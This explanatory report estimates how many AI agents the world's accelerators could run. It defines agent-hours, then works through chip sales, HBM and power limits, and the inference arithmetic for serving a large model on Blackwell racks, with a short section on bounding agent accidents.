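# How Many AI Agents the World's Computing Power Could Run

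## What an agent-hour is and what a ceiling on agent-hours claims

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents run on specialized chips in data centers. The world has a finite number of these chips and each can serve only so many agents, which sets a ceiling on how many agents can work at once and how many hours they can work in a year. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the hardware produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models. Interpreting this estimate requires knowing what counts as an agent, what counts as an hour, and what kind of claim a ceiling is.

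### Models, chips and sessions

A language model is a very large set of numbers. During training, a program adjusts these numbers over vast amounts of text until the model predicts text well. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips, so a chip that is training a new model is not running agents.

Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and they write one token at a time. The context is all the tokens a model can draw on when it produces the next one, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results its tools have returned. Agents work with long contexts and write little at each step. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.7 million requests to a commercial agent platform with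 more than 10,000 chips. The median request had 70,026 tokens of input, about the length of a short novel, and 188 tokens of output, about a paragraph.

The chips are accelerators, built for the calculations that AI models need. Epoch AI tracks sales of the main ones, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, but most of its figures are estimates because the companies seldom disclose exact sales. An accelerator comes packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that holds the model and the data it keeps for each session. The amount of memory varies a lot between chips. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more than its H100, according to Epoch AI, so careful counts of mixed chips use a common unit such as the H100-equivalent.

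An agent runs in a loop. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) defines a step as one call to the model with the conversation so far, which returns either an answer or a tool request. It defines a turn as everything from a user's message to the agent's reply, usually several steps, and a session as the sequence of turns that share one conversation.

The word "agent" is often used more loosely than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that there is no agreed definition, and that the company, which develops the Claude models, cannot reliably tell which requests to its public programming interface belong to the same session. Even a firm that serves many agents cannot simply count them, which is a good reason to start from the hardware instead.

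Li and Bye count one continuously running session as one agent. An agent-hour is one session running for one hour of clock time, whatever it accomplishes. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week, against 40 for a full-time employee, so it supplies the hours of 168/40 = 4.2 full-time employees. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert 1.9 billion agents on a cheap model into the working hours of 8 billion people. Few real sessions run nonstop. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, so most of the hours under a ceiling would consist of short bursts of work, one after another on the same chips.

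### What an agent-hour does not measure

An agent-hour includes time when the agent isn't generating text. Sreenivasa ran customer-service agents that waited a median of 2.7 seconds for each model reply. Replies were about 100 tokens long and each token took about 19 milliseconds, so generating the text took about two of those seconds. An agent that launches a long computation and waits for the result may generate text for only a small part of the hour.

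An agent-hour measures how long an agent runs, not how much human work it replaces. The two are easily confused because the best-known measure of agents' ability is also given in hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organization METR, reports the length of task at which an agent using each model is expected to succeed with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR, which tests AI models, stresses that this measures the difficulty of the task and not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that takes thirty minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours has logged half an agent-hour and replaced two hours of human work. If it had failed after thirty minutes, it would still have logged half an agent-hour but replaced no human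 work.

An agent-hour also doesn't measure whether a task gets finished. In a November 2026 test that appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models met the organization's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work, though every attempt used agent-hours. Large totals can mislead readers about what kind of work is possible, too. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since many people or parallel AI calls could share them. But a million agents with an hour each may be of little help in debugging a complex system, because each repair exposes the next fault.

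### Waiting agents, sub-agents and fast agents

Agent-hours include the time an agent spends waiting for a program to finish. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four agents to improve a small language model over 104 hours, which makes 416 agent-hours. One experiment could occupy the chips for hours before there was a result to evaluate. An agent with nothing to do until the result arrives writes no text, but its session is still working through the task.

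A chip can serve one agent while another waits, so the number of agents per chip depends on how much agents wait. Under this rule, anyone could therefore inflate the world's agent-hours by opening sessions that do nothing. The unit stays meaningful only if the figure for agents per chip comes from sessions with realistic pauses and counting stops when the task ends. Sreenivasa's conversations lasted 33 seconds on average, but the hosting platform kept each one's virtual machine reserved for another 15 minutes unless the client closed it. Counting the reserved time would multiply the hours by 28.

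The Athanor agents also had eight chips each for their experiments, 32 in all. Because those chips ran the experiments rather than the agents themselves, a count of the chips that serve agents should leave them out.

An agent may have sub-agents, helper copies that work on parts of its task. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a test that replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, pauses included, on different chips. Sub-agents appear in 44% of those sessions, up to ten at a time. SemiAnalysis counts live agent clients, so a main agent with ten helpers is one client even when several of its requests are in progress together. The session rule also counts it as one agent, so an hour of its work is one agent-hour. One could instead count eleven agents. Either convention works if the number of agents per chip is counted the same way. It would be a mistake to measure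 a chip on sessions without helpers and then assume that every session has ten. Helpers also work in parallel less often than a workflow diagram would suggest. Among requests that branched from the same point, Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% of pairs overlapped in time.

An agent that writes five times faster than another still logs one agent-hour per hour, so a count of agents can hide large differences in output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, so together they would produce as many words as 50 million copies working at human speed. SemiAnalysis shows that serving more clients on a chip usually raises its total output, up to some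 bottleneck, but each client receives tokens more slowly. A ceiling on agent-hours therefore has to specify the slowest output per agent that still counts as service.

### The formula and the argument

With the unit settled, the number of agents that can run at once is

N = C × s × a

where C is the number of chips in service, s the share of their capacity that goes to agents, and a the number of agents one chip can serve. A year has 8,760 hours, so the agent-hours in a year are

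H = 8,760 × N × u

where u, the utilization, is the fraction of the year for which the agent capacity is in use. With invented round numbers, 1 million chips, half of their capacity for agents and 20 agents per chip give N = 10 million. If they never stopped, they would log 87.6 billion agent-hours a year.

They would stop, because people sleep. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. If daytime demand exactly filled capacity, and day and night lasted twelve hours each, u would be about 0.59 and the total about 52 billion. Chip utilization is a poor guide to u, because on the same platform it fell only from 74.8% to 61.4% at night, far less than requests did.

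Behind the formula is a short argument:

1. Agents need accelerators.
2. The number of accelerators in service at any date is limited.
3. Each accelerator can serve only a limited number of agents, for a given model, context and speed floor.
4. So the number of agents that can run at once is limited, and with it the number of agent-hours in a year.

The argument is valid and combines physical and economic premises. Agents need accelerators for a physical reason, which is that producing each token takes a lot of arithmetic and data transfer to and from memory. This premise applies to models of the size that leading companies deploy, since an ordinary laptop can run a small model. The limit on the number of accelerators is economic, and more money would raise it over time. Li and Bye take the supply of HBM as the present bottleneck on production.

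The limit per chip depends on the chip's memory and processing speed, which are physical facts, and on choices about which model it runs, how long a context each agent gets and how slow a reply can be. A company that accepts a smaller model or slower replies can run more agents on the same hardware. The agent share s is also a choice, and outsiders mostly cannot see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things developers should report to the public.

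### Bounds, estimates and forecasts

A ceiling on agent-hours is a number that the true total cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Multiplying the best guesses for each factor does not produce a ceiling, because if each guess is as likely to be too low as too high, the product will be too low about half the time.

| Factor | Central value | High value (one chance in ten of exceeding it) |
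|---|---|---|
| Chips in service, C | 10 million | 15 million |
| Agent share, s | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Agents per chip, a | 10 | 40 |
| Product, N | 30 million | 360 million |

The high product, 360 million agents, is twelve times the central one, but it is rather unlikely because it takes roughly three high values together. If the errors in the factors are independent and multiplicative (log-normal), N has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 150 million agents, about five times the central product. On a logarithmic scale, that distance is √(ln²1.5 + ln²2 + ln²4) ≈ 1.6. The chance of passing 360 million is about one in forty. High outcomes would be more likely if the errors moved together, as when cheap chips are both plentiful and mostly used for agents.

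A bound that holds however companies divide their chips requires setting s to 1. With the other inputs at their high values, that gives 600 million, twenty times the central figure, and a planner may find a range that wide hard to use. A safer bound is always looser, but an author can make clear whether a given number is the bound or the central figure.

Even Epoch AI has used the term "upper bound" loosely. Stewart (2026), in the organization's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave its estimate as nearly 2 billion agents "at the upper bound", assuming cheap models. Li and Bye had reached 1.9 billion by applying measurements for one efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to a central assumption about hardware. That is the highest figure across their range of models, but it isn't a true upper bound, because more chips than the central case assumes, or an even more efficient model, would raise it.

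A ceiling also needs a named model and a date, because without them readers can't tell when the number is out of date. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so a ceiling one such year old would be too low by a factor of more than four. Epoch AI gave both a model and a date in a study of whether computing power is about to run short. It assumed that a single open model, Kimi K2.6, ran on every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 in existence at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in total.

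Unlike a ceiling, a forecast estimates how many agents people will run, so it must account for prices, demand and how good the agents are. The ceiling would still be correct if usage turned out to be a hundredth of it. Only usage above the ceiling, with the stated model, hardware and speed, would show a mistake.

### From agent-hours to accidents

Forecasts of adoption vary widely, and people preparing for accidents may not want to depend on them. A ceiling on agent-hours, together with a limit on how fast each agent acts, caps the number of actions that could go wrong, however popular agents become.

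Most of those actions are harmless. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents on its public interface and judged that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. On the platform of Zheng and colleagues, an agent working through its own tool loop started a new request every 8.3 seconds at the median, or about 430 an hour. Assuming one tool call per request, these figures imply about three irreversible actions per agent-hour. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the figures come from different groups of users and long pauses would lower the hourly average.

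Suppose now that agents cause one serious accident per million agent-hours. The rate is invented. The 10 million agents in the example above could log at most 87.6 billion agent-hours a year, and the expected number of accidents is the rate times the hours:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 87.6 billion = 87,600 a year

If adoption reached only a tenth of the ceiling, the expected number of accidents would be 8,760 a year. It could exceed 87,600 only if the accident rate or the hardware ceiling rose. A regulator might find it more useful to run the calculation in reverse. To keep expected accidents below 100 a year even with every agent running nonstop, the average rate would have to be less than one accident per 876 million agent-hours.

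The rate is the weak point. Faster agents take more actions in an hour, so a rate measured on slow agents will be too low for fast ones, and agents that work with one another may fail in ways that agents working alone do not. Many sessions also run the same model and share its faults. For a given rate, this does not change the expected number of accidents, but it bunches them together, so several years with few accidents could precede one with far more than 87,600.

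## How much hardware there is: chips, memory and power

The first factor in the formula is C, the number of chips in service. Nobody publishes a worldwide count, but outsiders can estimate it from chip sales, the supply of the memory that every accelerator needs, and the electricity that data centers use. The estimates agree fairly well for 2025 but differ widely for 2030, and the differences help identify what will limit C.

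### Chips sold

The fullest public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that uses company accounts, prices and press reports to estimate how many accelerators the largest chip designers have delivered. Epoch AI converts these into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second, because 8-bit numbers are a common format for inference. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many as an Nvidia H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. If C is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of agents per chip must also be measured per H100-equivalent.

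On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia had not yet reported its last quarter, so the stock at the start of the year was probably nearer 20 million. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google and about 580,000 from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together, or 4.5 million in all. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to roughly 7 million by the end of 2024, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which also gives a total of about 20 million.

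Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. Some are narrower, such as the one for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2024, which runs from 580,000 to 797,000 chips. The interval for Google's older TPU v5e in the same quarter runs from 184,000 to 443,000. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. Errors for different makers partly cancel in the total, but an error for Nvidia would not, because Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's computing capacity. Applying the full factor of 1.5 to 20 million gives a cautious range of 13 to 30 million.

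### Growth of sales and growth of the stock

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity is the sum of all these quarterly additions, so it can grow faster or slower than they do.

The table below uses the estimates above for 2024 and 2025 and then assumes that additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

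| Year | Added during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (million) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 7 | 4-fold |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3-fold |
| 2026, on trend | 33 | 53 | 2.6-fold |
| 2027, on trend | 83 | 136 | 2.6-fold |

After the boom of 2023 and 2024, the stock of chips grew faster than additions did because there were so few chips from earlier years. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. On this trend, companies are selling about 11 million H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2026. Even if sales then stopped growing, they would add about 45 million in 2027 and nearly double the stock.

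The row for 2026 is an extrapolation, but other evidence supports it. The trend implies that the stock grew about 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Li found. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, reported that Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 117% in a year. If each dollar bought 15% more computing than a year earlier, the computing power sold grew about 2.5-fold. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, found that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

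Juniewicz and You also saw some signs that growth is slowing, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation, in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

In *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 25.95 million physical chips in 2027, up 64.5%, which implies about 15.8 million in 2026. Dividing the 33 million H100-equivalents in the table by 15.8 million chips gives 2.1 per chip, which is plausible because Broadcom's recent TPUs averaged 2.5. Most of the growth in 2027 would come from chips that cloud companies design for themselves. DIGITIMES expects Google's shipments to rise 134% to 8.0 million and Nvidia's to rise only 18% to 9.1 million.

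If the average chip shipped in 2027 were no more powerful than in 2026, a 64.5% rise in shipments would add 54 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock to 107 million. For the stock to stay on the 2.5-fold trend and reach 136 million, the average chip would have to be about 52% more powerful. This looks achievable, because the average TPU that Broadcom shipped gained about 20% in a single quarter. A reasonable projection for chips delivered by the end of 2027 is therefore 107 to 136 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for errors in the starting figure.

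### The memory supply

These projections assume that factories can make the chips. An accelerator combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The manufacturer places them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic dies and does most of this packaging. Only three companies make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each accelerator needs logic dies, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits how many can be made.

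Packaging was the scarcest part of the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four largest US chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. That shortage eased as TSMC expanded, but memory then ran short. In the second half of 2025, the same four companies used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). US export controls had by then closed the Chinese market, where Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024, but US demand absorbed the supply this freed.

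Part of the reason is that newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, against 141 for the H200, so the memory in a million H200s would supply only about 490,000 B300s. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of AI chip component costs by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024.

Logic was less of a problem. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones and personal computers use the same kind of logic wafers, so AI chip designers can get more by outbidding other buyers. Other buyers use little HBM, so getting much more of it requires new production lines. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International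 Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also expects it to last until at least the end of that year.

This makes DIGITIMES's forecast hard to meet. Shipping 64.5% more accelerators takes 64.5% more HBM unless the average chip carries less of it. If each of the 26 million chips had as much HBM as a B300, they would need about 7.5 million terabytes. DIGITIMES lists HBM among the parts that may limit shipments, along with the glass fabric and substrates used in the package. Nvidia is considering versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less memory, which would allow more chips to be made from the same supply of HBM. That would raise C but might not raise the number of agents, because each running agent occupies memory.

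Memory supply is also a partial check on the sales figures. Epoch AI derives the designers' HBM consumption from its own estimates of chip sales, so consumption is not an independent count of chips, but it estimates the total supply of HBM separately. If the four designers had sold 1.5 times as many chips in 2025 as Epoch AI estimates, they would have needed at least 135% of the world's HBM supply. A stock of 30 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 is therefore hard to believe, unless the supply estimate is also much too low. The memory figures can't rule out the lower end of the range in the same way, because HBM can sit in warehouses or in unsold chips.

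### What the electricity supply implies

Chips in storage use no electricity, so power consumption is closer to what C is meant to measure. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. In its April report the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power:

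1,000 TWh / 8,760 h ≈ 114 gigawatts

The same division gives 55 gigawatts for 2025. Much of this power runs websites, storage and ordinary business software. The IEA projects that consumption by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, by 2030 these centers will use about as much as all other data centers combined. That would put AI at roughly 57 gigawatts in 2030, and working backward from the April projection gives about 18 gigawatts for 2025.

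Less than half of the power in an AI data center reaches the accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Cooling takes a significant part of the rest, and other server parts and the networks that link the chips also use power. Epoch AI similarly puts a whole site's power draw at about twice the rated power of its chips.

| Average power, gigawatts | 2025 | 2030 |
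|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 55 | 114 |
| AI-focused data centers | 18 | 57 |
| Accelerators themselves | 9 | 28 |

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so the 9 gigawatts of 2025 would run about 13 million of them. According to the sales figures, the stock grew from 7 to 20 million during that year, with an average of about 12 million. The inputs are too uncertain to expect such a close match. The estimates of growth differ more. The IEA estimates that electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing power tripled. More efficient chips and delays in installing them explain some of the difference, and AI-focused data centers may also house equipment that Epoch AI doesn't count.

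Converting the 28 gigawatts of 2030 into a number of chips requires a guess about how efficient the chips will be, and data on the largest sites can inform it. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's in Papillion, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and by June 2025 the largest had 300,000. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI energy use* reports that the largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months. These rates amount to 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold growth a year, so computing per watt at the largest sites has improved by about 40% a year.

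Suppose a new chip in late 2026 needs 500 watts per H100-equivalent. Google's TPU v6e, on sale since 2024, already needs only about 410. At 500 watts, 28 gigawatts would run 57 million H100-equivalents at full power around the clock. If efficiency then improved by 40% a year for three years, each would need about 180 watts, and the same power would run around 155 million. The number of installed chips could be higher than either figure, since chips do not always draw their maximum rated power.

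The largest operating site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated in September 2026 that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. About sixty such sites would use 57 gigawatts. China has some large sites, but their chips are weaker. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Even the largest site holds only a few percent of the world's AI computing power, so a count based on famous data centers would miss most of the chips.

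Other forecasts are much higher than the IEA's. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centers in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the present trend continues. An earlier forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, was for more than 50, as reported in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so 100 gigawatts there would mean roughly 140 worldwide. Some of the gap between 140 and the IEA's 57 is because Ostrovsky's figure is closer to peak demand, while the IEA's is an average over the year. But most of it comes from disagreement about how quickly power supplies can be built.

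Ostrovsky expects power supply to follow demand, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, and a company that has paid for the chips can usually pay for the power. He cites a 140-megawatt data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought online in 122 days with gas turbines. The existing US grid could also free 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partially shutting down at peak times. Ostrovsky concedes that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

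The IEA is more doubtful about gas turbines. Orders for them rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. A data center that relies on its own gas plant needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of American projects of this kind have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to power data centers by 2030, which would help but would not replace grid connections.

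### From delivery to operation

Epoch AI counts a chip once it is delivered and ready to install, which may be months before it runs anything. The buyer needs a building with power and cooling, and in many places the grid connection takes the longest. The IEA warned in November that planned data centers are pushing grids toward their limits. Fewer than 100 of these projects would together draw as much power as Britain does at its peak, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The plans are a poor guide to what will run, because developers will not complete every data center and will fill the completed ones with servers gradually.

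Financing can also cause delays. The largest technology companies can no longer pay for all this construction from their own funds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that the capital spending of five of them was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If investors lose confidence, chips could be delivered before the buildings meant to house them are finished.

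Even a short lag matters when the stock is growing this fast. If every chip starts work L months after delivery and the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the running fraction of all delivered chips is

2.6^(−L/12)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag between Nvidia's recorded sales and the date when OpenAI can use the chips, but the typical length is uncertain. The share of delivered computing power in service would be 79% with a lag of three months, 62% with six and 38% with a full year. Six months is a reasonable assumption, given that 122 days counts as an exceptionally fast build. With that lag, about 33 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents delivered by the end of 2026 would be in service by then. At the end of 2027, 75 to 85 million would be in service.

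Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this makes much less difference. The accelerators in its table sold before 2024 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 3% of the stock at the end of 2026. Scrapping all of them would reduce C by less than an extra month's delay in installation would. Failures reduce C in proportion to the share of chips out of service. If 5% were out of service at any moment (an invented figure), the 33 million would fall to about 31 million.

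### The tightest limit in 2027 and in 2030

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tightest limit for 2027. Its makers have sold out, and customers have offered to finance new production lines, which suggests that more money alone would not quickly increase supply. Electricity is a close second. About 80 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2027 would need roughly 80 gigawatts of site capacity, assuming 1.5 kilowatts for each one sold before 2026, 1 kilowatt for those sold in 2026 and 0.7 for those sold in 2027. The IEA's central projection has AI-focused data centers using an average of 57 gigawatts in 2030. If that projection is right, a lack of power may already be keeping some delivered chips idle in 2027. Memory still looks like the tighter limit because builders who can't get a grid connection can use gas turbines, though these are expensive, while accelerator designers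 can only put less HBM in each chip.

By 2030 electricity is likely to be the tighter limit. New memory lines should be producing by then, though Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as chips like Rubin move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 2.2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. Even if each drew only 180 watts, or 360 with the rest of the site included, they would need nearly 800 gigawatts. All of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. Ostrovsky's trend implies 140 gigawatts for the world, which would run fewer than 400 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of that stock. Growth in chip sales will therefore have to slow well before 2030, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far or power supplies grow several times faster than even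 the higher forecast assumes.

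## How many agents one chip can serve

The third factor in the formula, a, is the number of agents one chip can serve. It depends on how much arithmetic the chip can do per second, how fast it can read its memory and how much that memory holds. Agents use these resources in different proportions from chatbots, so a calculation that works for chatbots can give a result several times too high or too low for agents.

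### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles each request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once. During decode, it writes the output one token at a time and runs through all its layers for each token.

At every step the model relates the newest token to all the earlier ones, an operation called attention. This requires two sets of numbers, the keys and values, for each earlier token. Recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the chip keeps them in memory as the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step then reads all of it and adds one entry.

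The two stages strain different parts of the chip. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, compare them by the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. Suppose the chip multiplies a table of m × d weights by the data for L tokens. This takes 2mdL operations and moves md + dL + mL numbers, so the operations per number moved are

2mdL / (md + dL + mL)

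The ratio is just under 2 for one token (L = 1) and grows roughly as 2L while L is small compared with m and d. During prefill, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic limits its speed. During decode, it processes only one token per session at a time, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Batching makes decode more efficient because the chip reads the weights once to produce the next token for every session in the batch. But each session has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately. Batching therefore reduces the time per token spent reading weights but not the time spent reading caches, which dominates when contexts are long.

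The caches also take up memory. Zhao and Liu point out that a chip can run out of memory while its arithmetic units and its memory connection are both underused, a case that the usual analysis of computing bottlenecks leaves out. They find that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens, and sometimes past a million. The size of the cache depends on the model's design. In their 48-layer example model, ordinary attention needs about 39 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the memory on an H200. Multi-head latent attention, which stores the keys and values in compressed form, needs about 5 gigabytes.

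### A Blackwell rack running Kimi K2.6

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated these limits for Kimi K2.6 running on GB200 and GB300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation. It assumed that all the chips were in racks of 72 that work as a single system.

| | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 720 quadrillion | 1,080 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 576 | 576 |
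| High-bandwidth memory, terabytes | 13.4 | 20.7 |
| Racks sold by the end of 2025 | 27,000 | 21,000 |

Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. It uses the compressed form of attention. It is also a mixture of experts, a model with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them for each token, so producing a token involves only 32 billion of the weights.

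Epoch AI's basic request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, close to the average on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the calculation uses the longer of the two times for each stage.

Prefill requires one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token, or 64 billion operations per token and 512 trillion for the whole input. A GB200 rack performs these in 0.71 milliseconds, and attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Reading the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s = 0.87 milliseconds, regardless of how many requests are in the batch. The arithmetic therefore takes slightly longer than reading the weights for a single request, and much longer for a full batch.

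During decode, the rack reads the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds for the whole batch. It must also read every session's cache at each step. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token of context, so a session with 8,500 tokens adds about 300 megabytes to each step, or a total of 0.5 milliseconds over 1,000 steps. For a batch of B requests, the times in milliseconds are as follows.

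| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens per request | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens per request | 0.3 × B to 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Decode arithmetic is given as a range because Epoch AI first gives 0.3 × B, then uses 0.5 × B in its combined formula. It describes the first figure as the time for one step, but that figure fits the others only if it covers all 1,000 steps. With either figure, moving data takes longer than arithmetic throughout decode.

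### Chunked prefill and speculative decoding

During decode the arithmetic units are mostly idle, and during prefill the memory connection is. Chunked prefill uses this spare capacity by cutting the next batch's input into pieces and processing them while the current batch is decoding. The total time is then the larger of the two column sums. With 0.5 × B for decode arithmetic, this is

t = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

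The two terms are equal at B = 869. Below this batch size, adding requests raises the rack's total output, because more requests share each reading of the weights. Above it, arithmetic limits total output to 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or 667,000 tokens a second. At a batch of 869, chunked prefill raises output by two-thirds over running the two stages one after the other.

Using 0.3 × B instead moves the crossover to about 1,090 requests and the maximum to 770,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which treats attention separately, gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. These estimates differ by about 25%, which is small compared with the effect of context length.

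A rack can serve more users than it does at the crossover. At that point each session would in theory receive 767 tokens a second, far more than most users need. An operator can keep adding sessions, each getting a smaller share of the same total, until the speed per session falls to the lowest acceptable level or the memory is full.

Speculative decoding reduces how often a chip must read the weights and caches. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, so each correct guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode output at a given batch size but raise overall output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. It helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit. If every pass produces three tokens and wrong guesses add no work, the crossover falls from 869 requests to about 220.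 Speculative decoding is therefore more useful for giving a few users fast replies than for serving as many users as possible on a rack.

### From theory to totals

Real racks are slower than this because chips spend time communicating with one another and software schedules the work imperfectly. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. On average, the formulas overestimated speed fivefold, though by less in the runs with the highest output. The formulas fit the runs best with chips at 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. This delay alone limits a session to 200 tokens a second unless speculative decoding produces several tokens per step.

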